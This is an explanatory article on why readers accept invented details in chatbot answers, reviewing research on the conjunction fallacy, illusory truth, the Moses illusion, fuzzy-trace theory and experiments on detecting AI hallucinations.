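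In *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025) gave 16 small models 600 questions, each asking for five separate facts about one topic in the same answer. After four correct facts in a row, accuracy on the next fact rose from 30 to 57 percent. After three errors in a row, it fell from 45 to 24 percent.

Islam and colleagues suggest that errors snowball within an answer. But half of their topics came from Wikipedia's most-viewed pages and half from its least-viewed, so a run of correct facts may just mean that the topic is popular. Either way, one correct fact is evidence that the next is correct too, as in the worked example. If popularity explains most of the pattern, however, a correct fact should reassure readers less when they already know that their topic is obscure.

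### When extra detail makes a claim more convincing

Readers may also trust the gist because of the details. An answer that gives the number of students in a trial can look better informed than one that says only that tests reward guessing.

Treating a detailed answer as more probable than its gist conflicts with the conjunction rule of probability, which says that two claims can't be more probable together than either one is alone. "Tests reward guessing, and a trial with 212 students confirmed it" can't be more probable than "tests reward guessing", because each added detail could be wrong.

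People often break this rule. In 1983, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a man called Bill as intelligent but unimaginative, and good at mathematics but weak in the humanities. More than 85 percent of participants thought Bill was more likely to be an accountant who played jazz as a hobby than to play jazz as a hobby. Psychologists call this error the conjunction fallacy. According to *What can the conjunction fallacy tell us about human reasoning?*, a review of more than three decades of research, it affects experts as well as laypeople.

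Bovens and Hartmann offer a partial defence. Participants may treat the statements as reports from someone who might be unreliable, and a likely statement such as "Bill is an accountant" makes that person seem more reliable. Suppose Bill has a 90 percent chance of being an accountant and, independently, a 20 percent chance of playing jazz. If the source again has an even chance of being reliable, someone who hears only that Bill plays jazz should give that claim a probability of 0.43. Someone who hears both claims should give a probability of 0.52 to both being true.

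This doesn't break the conjunction rule, because the two people have heard different things. The person who heard both claims should still find the jazz claim alone slightly more probable, at 0.53, than the jazz and accountancy claims together. The defence therefore applies to readers who trust an answer more after reading its details, but not to readers who compare the long and short versions of a claim and judge the long one more probable.

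The evidence for this defence is weak. Jarvstad and Hahn (2009), in *Unreliable Sources and the Conjunction Fallacy*, tested it with 60 students and the description of Bill. If participants were inferring reliability, adding a likely statement should have made the fallacy more common, and adding an unlikely one should have made it rarer. Of the 20 people in each group, 12 committed the fallacy with the usual pair of statements, 12 with an extra likely statement and nine with an extra unlikely one. The differences weren't significant. But the groups were small, and participants didn't find the extra "likely" statement especially likely. In *Source Reliability and the Conjunction Fallacy*, Jarvstad and Hahn later found that people do infer reliability from how likely a statement is, but that this doesn't fully explain the fallacy.

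In the 2009 study, a cruder rule, that people judge a combined statement by averaging how believable its parts are, predicted who would commit the fallacy at least as well as Bovens and Hartmann's model. The rule classified 62 percent of participants correctly and the model 50 percent, although a difference of that size could be chance.

If readers do average the likelihoods of a sentence's parts, they can overrate sentences that combine a true gist with an invented detail. Suppose a reader thinks the gist is 95 percent likely to be true and the detail 30 percent likely. The whole sentence can't be more than 30 percent likely, but averaging gives about 63 percent, so the reader would accept a sentence they should have rejected given their own doubts about the detail.

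### Why detail is a fair sign of knowledge in people

Judges and lawyers have long treated detail as a sign of truth. The nineteenth-century legal scholar Mittermaier advised judges to give more credence to a witness who could supply "the smallest side details of an event" (quoted in Sporer and Masip, 2023, *Millennia of legal content criteria of lies and truths*). In 1989, the psychologists Brad Bell and Elizabeth Loftus showed that trivial details in testimony, such as which items someone bought in a shop, can influence mock jurors' judgments of guilt.

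Trusting details because the gist is right makes some sense. According to *The interaction of truthful and deceptive information* (2019), research consistently finds that liars give fewer details than truth-tellers. Inventing a detail takes effort, and the liar has to remember it and may get caught if someone checks it. Sporer and Masip cite the Roman orator Quintilian, who advised speakers to invent only what nobody could check and to connect a falsehood to something acknowledged to be true.

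Even among people, detail seems to be a less dependable sign of truth when someone mixes lies with truth. In *The interaction of truthful and deceptive information*, 144 students had to convince an interviewer that they had completed two errands, although some had done only one and others neither. Lies were more detailed when the other half of the student's account was true. This result came from an exploratory analysis and needs confirmation, but it is relevant because most AI answers with fabricated details also place false claims next to true ones.

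Not every kind of detail adds credibility. In *Perceived memory credibility* (Nadel and Simon, 2024), 825 people rated written accounts of personal memories. Details tied to the event, such as when and where it took place, made an account more credible than general facts or commentary did. But credibility didn't rise steadily with the number of details, and among accounts made up entirely of details about the event, those with the fewest got the highest ratings. These results may not carry over to chatbots, because most details in their answers are facts about the world rather than memories, but they are a reason to doubt that adding specifics always persuades.

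Health misinformation has been slightly more credible when it included scientific-looking specifics. *Alternative science against the corrupt elites?* describes an experiment in which 900 adults in Singapore read false claims about COVID-19 vaccines or genetically modified food. People found a version with a formal tone, structured reasoning and invented statistics more credible than a plain version, by about four tenths of a standard deviation. The advantage mostly disappeared when the text also included complaints about censorship. Because the tone, reasoning and statistics changed together, the experiment doesn't show how much the invented numbers contributed. The main claims were also false, so the experiment shows that this combination can make a false gist more credible, but not whether readers believed the statistics.

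### The price of being precise

Precision is also useful. If someone asks when Einstein was born, "the nineteenth century" is a safer answer than "14 March 1879" but much less informative. Ilan Yaniv and Dean Foster described this trade-off between accuracy and informativeness in 1995. They found that people often prefer a narrow estimate that just misses the truth to a wide one that contains it.

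How much precision is worth risking depends on the cost of an error. Ellinger and Groh use a score that makes this explicit. A wrong answer gets −1 and no answer gets 0. A correct answer gets between 0 and 1, depending on how far it narrows down a period of 1,000 years, measured on a logarithmic scale. A correct full date gets 1, and a correct year gets

$$\frac{\log(1000/1)}{\log(1000 \times 365)} \approx 0.54$$

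If a model is certain of the year and has a probability *p* of getting the full date right, giving the full date earns 2*p* − 1 on average. This is more than the 0.54 earned by giving only the year only if *p* is above 0.77. The threshold is the same when the year is uncertain, provided *p* is the chance that the full date is right given that the year is right. When Qwen, Gemma and Ministral had the right year, they got the full date right 73, 60 and 51 percent of the time, so by this measure all three would have done better to give only the year.

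If errors carry no penalty, the threshold drops to 0.54, and Qwen and Gemma should give the full date. A reader who can't tell a wrong date from a right one never notices an error, so the full date always looks like the better answer to them.

### Are readers being irrational?

People who are unsure often choose a coarser description that is still informative (Ellinger, Fichtl and colleagues, *Granuscore*, 2026). A friend who knows only roughly when a film came out will probably say "the late nineties". If the friend gives you the exact day, that is evidence that they know it.

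Language models are much less consistent about this. *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap* (2024), a study of Google's older PaLM models, found that a prominent source of factual errors was answers more detailed than the model's knowledge could support. On SimpleQA, when GPT-5 didn't produce the right answer, it still gave a specific one about nine times out of ten, so a specific answer was very weak evidence that the model knew.

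Some models behave differently. When Claude Mythos Preview didn't produce the right answer to the multilingual questions described earlier, it gave a specific wrong one less than one time in five. The two tests used different questions, so they can't rank the models, but they show that the reliability of a precise answer can vary widely between models. A reader who knew these rates could reasonably trust a date from one model and doubt the same date from another, but few readers will know them.

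Developers could make precision a better sign of accuracy. Ellinger and Groh collected 20 answers from a model to each question about dates and places and found the most specific value on which at least 16 agreed. They then trained the model to give that value or, if the answers had too little in common, to say that it didn't know. If the answers gave different days but the same year, for instance, the model learned to give just the year. After this training, Ministral's accuracy on dates rose from 38 to 70 percent. On other kinds of question, all four trained models gave vaguer answers more often where they had originally been less confident.

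If a model gives the same wrong answer 20 times, training with this method reinforces the error. On one set of questions, Gemma often gave wrong answers after training where it had previously declined to answer.

It is therefore sometimes reasonable to trust details because the gist is right. Readers who judge a sentence by averaging its parts are making a mistake whoever wrote it. But if the source is a person who becomes vague when unsure, it is reasonable to trust them more after they get something right and to take precision as a sign of knowledge. The same habits can mislead people reading a chatbot's answers, because chatbots don't reliably give vaguer answers when they are more likely to be wrong.

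Experience may not correct those assumptions quickly. People can often tell from what they already know whether a chatbot's main claim is right, but they rarely look up a page number or the size of a trial. They could use a chatbot for months, see it get the gist right almost every time, and learn very little about how accurate its details are.

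## How do fluency and repetition make a detail feel true?

Readers can also come to believe a detail without forming any view of its source. Psychologists call the felt ease of taking in a sentence processing fluency, and many of them think people use it as a sign of truth.

On this account, a sentence that is easy to read feels right, and you judge it to be true without working out why it was easy. The sentence may fit what you know, the print may be clear, or you may have read the same words yesterday. According to *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers*, people notice a feeling more readily than its cause. In 1999, the psychologists Reber and Schwarz changed only the colour contrast of printed statements. Calio, Musch and Nadarevic report that people were more likely to judge a statement true if the contrast made it easier to read.

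Ease of reading is a poor guide to whether the details in an AI answer are true, because a language model writes invented details as smoothly as true ones. In the sample answer about tests that reward guessing, the invented sentence about 212 students is as easy to read as the true one about DeepSeek-V3. Ease is often a reasonable guide when judging an argument as a whole, since a coherent argument is easier to follow than a muddled one.

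### Reading it twice

Most of the evidence comes from studies of repetition. In 1977, Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino asked people to rate how valid they found a list of statements, then had them rate lists that mixed repeated and new statements two and four weeks later. *That’s just like, your opinion, man* gives examples of the statements, such as the false claim "Divorce is found only in technically advanced societies". People rated repeated statements as more valid than new ones, whether or not they were true, which is known as the illusory truth effect.

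In 2010, Dechêne and colleagues combined 51 studies and found that truth ratings for repeated and new statements differed by about half a standard deviation. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants and found a smaller difference, 0.37 standard deviations, after correcting for signs that small studies with weak results were missing. If ratings follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.37 means that a repeated statement gets a higher rating than a new one about 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if repetition had no effect.

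Henderson, Simons and Barr (2021), in *The Trajectory of Truth*, tested 567 people immediately, a day, a week and a month after they first saw a set of statements. Repeated statements still seemed truer than new ones after a month, but by a smaller margin. Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, showed people trivia statements up to 27 times and found that perceived truth rose with the number of repetitions.

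A chatbot can repeat an invented detail, such as a figure, in its closing summary or in reply to a follow-up question. The detail may also appear elsewhere once someone has copied it. In an experiment reported in *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings* (Nadarevic, Reber and colleagues, 2020), people rated headlines they had already seen as truer than new ones, even when the repeated headlines came from made-up news outlets and the new ones from outlets they trusted.

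### When readers know better

In *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth* (2015), Lisa Fazio and colleagues found that repetition raised belief even in statements that contradicted what participants knew. They used a quiz after the experiment to establish what each participant knew. Researchers had long assumed that repetition affects only statements whose truth people don't know.

They compared two models of how this could happen. In one, readers consult their knowledge only if a statement doesn't feel easy. In the other, they rely on ease only if they find no relevant knowledge. Let *K* be the probability that a reader retrieves the relevant knowledge, *F* the probability that ease leads them to answer "true", and *G* the probability that they answer "true" when guessing. The two models give these probabilities of accepting a false statement:

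$$P_{\text{ease first}} = F + (1-F)(1-K)\,G$$

$$P_{\text{knowledge first}} = (1-K)\,\bigl[F + (1-F)\,G\bigr]$$

Suppose *K* is 0.9, *G* is 0.5, and repetition raises *F* from 0.2 to 0.3. Acceptance of the false statement then rises from 24 to 33.5 percent if ease comes first, but only from 6 to 6.5 percent if knowledge comes first.

Fazio's data favoured the model in which ease comes first. *Rethinking Knowledge’s Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) disputes this. Its reanalysis of seven earlier data sets, using a revised knowledge-first model, did not clearly favour either model. A new experiment with 198 people included blatantly false statements, where the models differ most. Repetition raised belief in these by 0.17 standard deviations, compared with 0.25 for plausible false statements and 0.37 for true ones. The knowledge-first model fitted these data much better. It also did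 better in a second experiment, but in that experiment a hint that made the right answer easier to recall did not weaken the effect of repetition, which casts some doubt on the idea that knowledge protects people.

This dispute hardly matters for many invented details. Someone who has no idea how many students took part in a trial has a *K* of zero, which makes the two formulas identical. The models differ only for errors that the reader could have caught.

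### From the gist to a new detail

So far, this section has covered repetition of the same statement. The harder question is whether reading or already knowing a gist makes a different statement with new details seem truer.

Repeating a statement's meaning in different words can also make it seem truer. Ye and colleagues found an average effect of 0.63 for paraphrases and 0.36 for word-for-word repeats, but the difference was not significant, and only 16 of their 366 results came from paraphrases. The literature calls this "gist repetition", although a paraphrase restates the original without adding a detail.

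Changing one detail of a familiar claim can reverse the effect of repetition, so that people believe the claim less than a new one. In their fourth experiment, Nadarevic and colleagues showed 80 people headlines such as one saying that Turkey produces 70 percent of the world's hazelnuts. They then showed some of the headlines again with a single term changed, such as Italy in place of Turkey. On a scale from 1 to 6, the average truth rating was 3.91 for exact repeats, 3.37 for new headlines and 3.14 for altered ones.

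McLennan's half-familiar trivia claims, by contrast, seemed about as true as new ones. This may be because they didn't conflict with what people had read. For example, a river can flow northwards and also be the longest in Asia, but Turkey and Italy can't both grow 70 percent of the hazelnuts.

Evidence is mixed on whether having seen a topic before makes new statements about it seem truer. Arkes and colleagues found that it did when people had already read other statements on the topic, as Begg, Armour and Kerr had found earlier. But in *Repetition effects in memory and truth assessments* (2023), people who had seen whole claims later found them truer, while people who had seen only single words from the claims did not.

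A new statement gains credibility more reliably if it follows from an earlier one. For *Illusory implications*, Mikell and Powell (2025) wrote 24 false premises about history, each paired with a second statement that the premise either implied or ruled out. One premise was that the Tour de France has taken place every year since 1903, which implies the false statement that it continued through both world wars. Another was that no US astronauts have died since the Challenger explosion in 1986, which rules out the true statement that the space shuttle Columbia disintegrated over Texas in 2003.

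In three experiments with more than 1,000 people in total, reading a premise raised belief in what it implied and lowered belief in what it ruled out, even though Mikell and Powell had told most participants that the statements could be true or false. The effects were small, and in two of the experiments the uncertainty range for the effect extended close to zero. When Mikell and Powell presented the premises as facts to a separate group, the estimated effect was about twice as large, though too uncertain for a close comparison. That group is more like chatbot readers who believe the gist.

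The effect occurs even when the new statement doesn't follow logically. Zhou and Ding (2025), in *Repetition increases the perceived truth of inferred statements*, also tested relations that don't carry over from one pair to the next. (If Ann likes Ben and Ben likes Cara, Ann may still dislike Cara.) People still judged the mistaken conclusions truer than unrelated new statements.

In the sample answer, someone who accepts that tests reward guessing may find it more believable that students guess more when a blank scores nothing. If fit with the gist is what matters, an invented result should be more believable when it agrees with the gist than when it contradicts it. The fit shouldn't make the figure of 212 students or the names Marlow and Teague more believable, because the gist implies nothing about them. They could still seem more believable because they appear in the same sentence as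 a believable result, but these experiments didn't test that.

### Ease, familiarity or fit?

Fluency is the most common explanation of the illusory truth effect, but there are others, such as familiarity. You recognise a repeated statement and take that as a reason to believe it. Familiarity can't be the full explanation, since better colour contrast makes even a new statement seem truer. But the two are hard to separate, because ease can itself create a feeling of familiarity. People are more likely to say, wrongly, that they studied the word "boat" earlier if it comes at the end of a sentence about stormy seas, where it is easy to predict.

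The altered headlines are a bigger problem for both explanations. If ease or familiarity were enough, the claim about Italian hazelnuts should have seemed truer after people read the one about Turkish hazelnuts. In their referential theory, Christian Unkelbach and Sarah Rom proposed instead that people judge a statement by how many related things they have in memory and how well these fit together. In this account, repetition strengthens the links between Turkey and hazelnuts, and the claim about Italy then conflicts with them.

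Unkelbach and Rom's best evidence, which Mikell and Powell review, is that people responded faster to statements that contradicted earlier ones than to new statements, but found the contradictions less true. The faster responses mean the contradictions were probably easier to process, so the result is hard to explain if people rely on ease alone. Unkelbach and Rom had not warned participants that the first statements might be false, so some may have believed them. But Mikell and Powell did give that warning and still found that contradicted statements lost credibility.

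Fit with memory doesn't explain the colour contrast result, however, so both processes are probably at work. Neither explains why ease should feel like truth. Hassan and Barber argue that true things are often easier to process in everyday life, so people learn to treat ease as a marker of truth. Ye and colleagues cite a supporting experiment in which participants learned to associate ease with falsehood, and the illusory truth effect reversed. People seem to learn the usual association early and without much reflection, since the effect appears in children as young as five.

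If people learned to treat fluency as a sign of truth, they could in principle unlearn this for chatbots, but only by checking enough details to find out which fluent sentences were false.

### Can it happen on a first reading?

Someone who reads an AI answer only once sees most of its details for the first time. The closest evidence for this situation concerns truthiness, an effect in which information related to a claim can make the claim seem truer without being evidence for it.

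Newman, Garry and colleagues (2012), in *Nonprobative photographs (or words) inflate truthiness*, showed students the names of celebrities and gave them about three seconds to judge a claim about each one. For half the students the claim was "This famous person is alive", and for the other half it was "This famous person is dead". Some names came with a photograph of the person at work. When students didn't know a name well, the photograph made them more likely to answer "true" to either claim.

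In another experiment, 54 students saw unfamiliar names with either photographs or short descriptions, and the descriptions raised belief about as much as the photographs did. The description of John Key, then prime minister of New Zealand, mentioned his sex, ethnicity and hair, and included the words "political leader" and "podium". In a further experiment, photographs also made difficult trivia claims seem truer, such as the claim that macadamia nuts belong to the same evolutionary family as peaches. Newman and colleagues suggest that a picture or description helps people call up related thoughts and images, which they then mistake for evidence.

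An AI answer surrounds each invented detail with related text, which could make the detail feel true, as a picture beside a claim can. But the effect may be small. In a set of later experiments, the average effect of pictures was only 0.23 standard deviations. Nadarevic and colleagues found no significant effect of pictures in three experiments, with 87, 91 and 64 people. They suspect that stronger cues, such as the name of a trusted source, masked it. The effect also seems to occur only when the same person sees some claims with pictures and others without. Nearly every claim in a chatbot's answer has related text around it, so there may be no such contrast.

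The photographs raised belief in opposite claims, just as the accurate claims in Szegőfi's experiments did. But truthiness alone doesn't seem to explain the dressing-up effect. If an accurate claim helped only by supplying context, an implausible claim about octopuses should help too, because it brings octopuses to mind just as well. In Szegőfi's experiments, the implausible companion claims didn't help.

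None of these experiments varied how easy a true gist was to read and then measured belief in a separate false detail. Researchers could give two groups versions of the sample answer that differ only in whether the first sentence is written plainly or awkwardly, then ask only whether the trial with 212 students took place. Until someone runs such a test, the idea that an easily read gist makes a separate detail feel true on a first reading is plausible but unproven. It is more plausible that the detail's own smooth wording or assertive tone makes it more believable, whatever the gist.

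### What reduces the effect

General warnings do surprisingly little. These are the average effects of repetition that Ye and colleagues found under different conditions at the first reading, in standard deviations:

| Condition at the first reading | Average effect of repetition |
|---|---|
| People only read or listened | 0.47 |
| People did an unrelated task, such as rating interest | 0.42 |
| People judged whether each statement was true | 0.10 |
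| No warning that some statements might be false | 0.44 |
| A warning that some statements might be false | 0.34 |
| A sign that the particular statement was false | −0.18 |

The difference between the two warning conditions was not significant once Ye and colleagues accounted for other features of the studies. Mattavelli, Bianchi and Motterlini (2025) review research showing that money and advice from a reliable source don't remove the effect either. Many chatbots have a notice under the text box saying that the model can make mistakes, which is the kind of general warning that made little difference.

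Judging each statement at the first reading helped much more, perhaps because it prompts people to use what they know. This benefit seems to fade after about two days, and people who know nothing about a detail have little to judge it by. Marking particular statements as false worked best, and on average it made repeated statements less believable than new ones. But somebody has to check a detail before it can be marked as false.

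## Why do readers miss wrong details they could have caught?

Readers miss some wrong details, such as the invented trial with 212 students in the sample answer, because they know nothing that contradicts them. But they can also miss mistakes they know enough to catch. Suppose a chatbot writes that Neil Armstrong and Michael Collins walked on the Moon in July 1969. Many people know that Buzz Aldrin walked there with Armstrong while Collins stayed in orbit, and some of them would still miss the mistake.

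### The Moses illusion

When asked "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?", people usually answer "two", although in the Bible it was Noah who took them. Erickson and Mattson first studied this mistake in 1981, using four such questions and warning people that some questions might be unanswerable. In *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* (Speckmann and Unkelbach, 2020), people who knew the right name still missed the wrong one 52.3 percent of the time. The rate fell to 26.5 percent when they judged true-or-false statements that began with the wrong name.

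People often fail to report a wrong term in a question even when they can say that the question has no answer. Speckmann and Unkelbach gave 200 people an online multiple-choice quiz in which one option was always "This question can't be answered in this form". Half of the 40 questions contained a wrong term. People chose the option for only about a third of these, and for about 2 percent of the sound questions. Most of the failures are therefore probably not cases where people notice the error but assume that a question must have an answer.

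Afterwards, the researchers asked directly for each correct term, such as the name of the man who took the animals onto the ark. People knew it 73 percent of the time, but in 52 percent of those cases they had still missed the error. Out of every 100 errors, people missed about 54, and in about 38 of those they knew the correct term. Ignorance therefore explains only around 30 percent of the misses. It would explain a much larger share for AI answers on obscure subjects, since these questions were about common knowledge.

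Carelessness doesn't explain much either. In another experiment, with 315 students, some gained 30 cents for each correct answer and lost 30 cents for each wrong one, so they could earn up to €12. They still missed 40 percent of the errors, while students with no money at stake missed 48 percent.

### Why Moses gets through and Nixon doesn't

The Moses illusion disappears if the question says that Nixon took the animals onto the ark. Kamas, Reder and Ayers (1996), in *Partial matching in the Moses illusion*, attribute this to how people search their memory. A reader compares the terms of the question with a remembered event and accepts the match once enough of them fit. Moses is a biblical figure like Noah, so he fits well enough, but Nixon has nothing in common with the rest of the story. Stricter matching would be of little use, because people rarely ask about something in the exact words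 you learned it in.

Earlier experiments by Reder and Kusbit make several simpler explanations unlikely. People found it easier to answer the intended question than to report the error, so they probably weren't noticing the error and politely ignoring it. They probably weren't skipping the wrong word either, because they spent, if anything, slightly more time on it when they missed the error. Trouble recalling the story is also an unlikely cause, because studying the facts beforehand made people's answers faster and more accurate but helped them catch hardly any more errors.

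The rest of the sentence can also determine whether people notice a wrong word. Büttner's doctoral thesis, *Moses and the Ark* (2002), summarises experiments in which Barton and Sanford asked people where the survivors of an accident should be buried. When the accident was a bicycle crash, between 73 and 93 percent of people noticed the problem, depending on the wording. When it was a plane crash, only 26 to 46 percent did. The word "survivors" is equally wrong in both, but burials fit a plane crash better.

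Readers of AI answers are likely to face this problem because a language model produces words that are likely in their context, so its wrong details will usually be near fits like Moses rather than obvious misfits like Nixon. Michael Collins was on the same mission as Armstrong and Aldrin, and the wrong dissertation titles that chatbots gave for Adam Kalai were all about the right sort of subject. Through partial matching, a correct gist could also make a wrong detail harder to notice, since it brings to mind a real event that the detail nearly fits. But these experiments varied how well the detail fitted and didn't compare true gists with false ones, so a familiar but false story might make a wrong detail just as hard to notice.

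### What helps people notice

Researchers have tried many ways of weakening the illusion. The table shows the share of errors that people missed. The last row comes from Speckmann and Unkelbach, and the rest come from Büttner's summary of studies published between 1981 and 2001. The tasks differed, so the rows aren't comparable.

| Change | Missed without it | Missed with it |
|---|---|---|
| The wrong name is less closely related to the right one | 29% | 16% |
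| The sentence stresses the wrong name ("It was Moses who...") instead of another word | 34% | 9% |
| The instructions stress accuracy | 33% | 18% |
| An earlier question brings up something that sets Moses apart, such as the sea he parted | 42% | 30% |
| The wrong word is in capitals | 34% | 25% |
| People study the correct facts first | 35% | 31% |
| People can earn up to €12 | 48% | 40% |

Some of these improvements are less impressive than they look. A reader who calls every sentence wrong will never miss an error, so the share of errors people catch means little without the false alarm rate, which here is the share of sound questions they reject. Kamas and colleagues measured both. In one experiment, putting a word in capitals helped people catch errors but also raised the false alarm rate from 4 to 9 percent. People got better at telling flawed questions from sound ones, but they also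 became more suspicious of any question with a word in capitals.

In another experiment, some people only had to look for errors, not answer the questions. They were more willing to call questions flawed, but not significantly better at telling which ones were. The study that found a large effect from stressing the wrong name had no sentences without errors for comparison, so Kamas and colleagues suspect that this willingness explains part of that effect too.

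Expertise helps readers catch wrong details, but not all of them. Cantor and Marsh (2017), in *Expertise effects in the Moses illusion*, asked biology and history graduate students questions such as "In what US state were the forty-niners searching for oil?" (They were searching for gold.) The students missed fewer errors in their own field and were less likely to repeat them later, but they still missed some, even when the errors were bolded and underlined. An expert who reads through an AI answer to check it could therefore approve a mistake that they would have corrected if asked about it directly.

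*Memory and the Moses illusion* reports that people also catch more errors when errors are more common. If this carries over to chatbots, readers will catch a smaller share of mistakes as models make fewer of them, though the total number readers accept could still fall. The study also found that missing an error harms later memory.

### Remembering the meaning but not the words

The psychologists Valerie Reyna and Charles Brainerd developed fuzzy-trace theory, which holds that readers store a text's exact wording and its meaning, or gist, separately and at the same time. Memory for the wording fades quickly, while memory for the gist lasts. Even when people have both, they tend to reason from the gist, which can include more than the main claim of an answer.

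Most people remember the Moon landing as American astronauts walking there in 1969. A sentence that names Collins instead of Aldrin fits that memory. A reader who has also stored Aldrin's name could reject the sentence, but may never consult that memory because the meaning already seems right. So the theory predicts, as partial matching does, that readers will miss wrong details that fit a true account. In this explanation, the preference for meaning must cause most of the misses. If people missed errors mainly because they had forgotten the exact facts, studying those facts just beforehand should have helped far more than it did.

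The theory becomes more useful when it comes to delay. Suppose a reader spots the mistake about Collins on the day and meets the claim again later. Let *v* be the probability that they still remember this particular claim and that it was wrong. If they don't, let *g* be the probability that they accept it because it fits what they remember. The probability that they now accept the claim is

$$P(\text{accept}) = (1-v)\,g$$

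If *g* is 0.7 for a detail that fits the gist and 0.1 for one that clashes with it, and *v* falls from 0.8 on the first day to 0.3 a month later, acceptance of the fitting detail rises from 14 to 49 percent, while acceptance of the clashing one rises only from 2 to 7 percent. The advantage of a fitting detail should grow as memory for the exact claim fades. This prediction doesn't depend on the particular numbers used here, which are made up.

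Delay should affect readers differently if they never noticed a problem. Someone who believed in the trial with 212 students will probably forget the number first and remember that a trial confirmed the point. The false detail is then part of the gist they took from the answer, and it is harder to check because they no longer have a number or a name to look up.

In *The Power of the Truth Bias*, Pantazi, Kissine and Klein (2018) tested a situation close to that of a reader who knows a claim is false. In their first experiment, 74 students heard two crime reports in which a male and a female voice took turns, and had been told which voice was giving false information. The false statements made one crime sound worse and the other milder. The students still judged the offender whose crime sounded worse more harshly, by about half a standard deviation, and they misremembered false statements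 as true more often than the reverse.

Half of the students also had to count forms of the French verb *avoir* while they listened. According to an influential earlier theory, people believe whatever they understand and need spare attention to reject it afterwards, so counting should have made the false statements more influential. Counting worsened memory in general, but it didn't increase the false statements' influence on the students' judgments or selectively make the students remember them as true. The bias towards remembering statements as true also appeared in two experiments with 43 participants each, one with coloured text and one where true and false statements were equally common.

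In a fourth experiment, again with 43 students, the statements appeared one at a time below a short summary, each with a label saying whether it was true. The overall bias disappeared. Pantazi and colleagues suggest that a list makes it easier to store each statement with its label, or that a coherent story makes its parts seem truer. Either explanation could apply to AI answers written as connected prose. But the experiments being compared were small and also differed in other ways, such as how the researchers marked the false statements.

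The researchers in these experiments had already pointed out the false statements, so nobody had to find an error. The results therefore show how easily people lose track of what they know to be false. We would expect this from fuzzy-trace theory, but the students took the memory test in the same session, so the experiments can't show whether the problem grows with time.

### Two small studies with AI text

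In *How do Humans Process AI-generated Hallucination Contents*, Zhu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of missed errors in readers' brain activity using EEG, which records electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. The 27 participants, mostly students, looked at a picture for six seconds and then read an AI-written sentence about it, one word at a time. They judged correctly 84 percent of the time whether the sentence matched the picture. Specialist knowledge hardly mattered because everyone had just seen the picture.

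When participants recognised an error, the false word produced a stronger response than true words did, starting about a tenth of a second after it appeared. When they missed the error, responses to false and true words did not differ significantly. The researchers suggest that fluent, plausible errors fail to trigger the processes people use to check facts.

The evidence for this is thin. The researchers calculate that their study could reliably detect only medium-to-large effects. Judging by the accuracy figures, each person missed only around seven of about 60 false sentences. Single EEG responses are very noisy, and an average over seven of them is nearly three times as noisy as an average over the other 53.

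Zhu and colleagues also trained programs to classify words from the recordings. The programs distinguished recognised errors from true words very well, but did little better than chance at distinguishing missed errors from true words. The second result isn't good evidence for the main finding. If missed errors produced the same response as true words, the programs should have distinguished missed errors easily from recognised errors, but they were close to chance there too. The most likely explanation is that the programs had too few missed errors to learn from.

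Other evidence suggests that people do sense that something is wrong. In *Moses Illusions, Fast and Slow* (2025), people who fell for the illusion were less confident in their answers, even when they had little opportunity to deliberate. The EEG study could easily have missed such a weak signal. If readers of AI answers have the same reaction, a vague feeling that something is off would be a good reason to reread the sentence.

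Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Annotating Hallucinations in Question-Answering using Rewriting*, tested whether people look harder for errors when they rewrite an AI answer than when they highlight its mistakes. In a laboratory, 40 people each corrected 15 answers, using either Google or GPT-4o to check facts. The answers came from the Chinese part of Mu-SHROOM, a collection of AI answers in which earlier participants had highlighted the errors. The rewriters marked more text as wrong than the highlighters had. On average, at least half of the rewriters changed 269 tokens (words or parts of words) per answer, while at least half of the highlighters had marked 195.

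Partial matching is a possible reason. Someone highlighting errors can ask whether "Moses" seems to fit, while rewriting the sentence requires thinking about which name belongs there. Knowledge of the subject may also have helped. Many of the questions were about history or art, and the 15 participants from outside computer science, most of whom had studied humanities, deleted about a quarter more text than the others.

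However, the highlighters were different people, and they could check facts only on Wikipedia. Liu and colleagues also counted all deleted text as errors, which inflates the result. For example, one answer wrongly named *Sex, Lies, and Videotape* as David Sandberg's first film and said it had won the Palme d'Or. The participant put in the right film and deleted the sentence about the prize. The deleted sentence counted as an error, although *Sex, Lies, and Videotape* did win the prize.

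## Do readers of AI answers accept invented details?

In larger experiments, people consistently rate AI answers with fabrications as less accurate than sound ones, but they still accept many fabrications, especially subtle ones. Most of these experiments changed an answer's main claim along with its details, so they can't show whether a correct gist makes readers more likely to believe a false detail. The best evidence on this comes from an experiment that kept a model's conclusion unchanged and added an invented detail to its reasoning. When the conclusion was correct, about half of the readers failed to report an error.

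### How many fabrications do readers catch?

In *Fakes of Varying Shades*, Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) took 54 questions from TruthfulQA, a collection of general questions on subjects such as health, law and finance. They had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 write three answers to each question: a genuine one, which they checked by hand; one with a minor fabrication, meant to be subtle and believable; and one with a major fabrication, meant to be noticeable.

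The 419 participants each read 18 answers to different questions, six of each type, and rated their accuracy from 1 to 5. About half of them also saw a warning with every answer. These are the results for the 207 people who saw no warning:

| Type of answer | Average rating | Called accurate | Unsure | Called inaccurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 3.98 | 72% | 19% | 9% |
| Minor fabrication | 3.29 | 50% | 25% | 25% |
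| Major fabrication | 2.56 | 27% | 24% | 48% |

People accepted half of the minor fabrications and about a quarter of the major ones. Before rating accuracy, they could also "like" an answer. Across both groups, they liked 52 percent of the answers with minor fabrications and 71 percent of the genuine ones.

Nahar and colleagues describe these detection rates as at or below chance, which seems too harsh. Chance would be 50 percent if people had to choose between "accurate" and "inaccurate", but they could also say they were unsure. A better comparison is the false alarm rate, the share of genuine answers that people called inaccurate. That was only 9 percent, compared with 25 percent for answers with minor fabrications, so people were nearly three times as likely to reject an answer if it contained a minor fabrication.

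As in the half-truth study, people rated each text as a whole, so someone who spotted a false detail could easily give the same score as someone who missed it.

### Fabrications that changed the main claim

In many of these answers, the gist wasn't true anyway. One question asked what colour the sun is when viewed from space. The genuine answer was that it appears white, and the minor fabrication gave it a "pale violet hue". The colour is what the question asked for, so changing it makes the main claim false. (In the major fabrication, the sun was neon green and space agencies were keeping it secret.)

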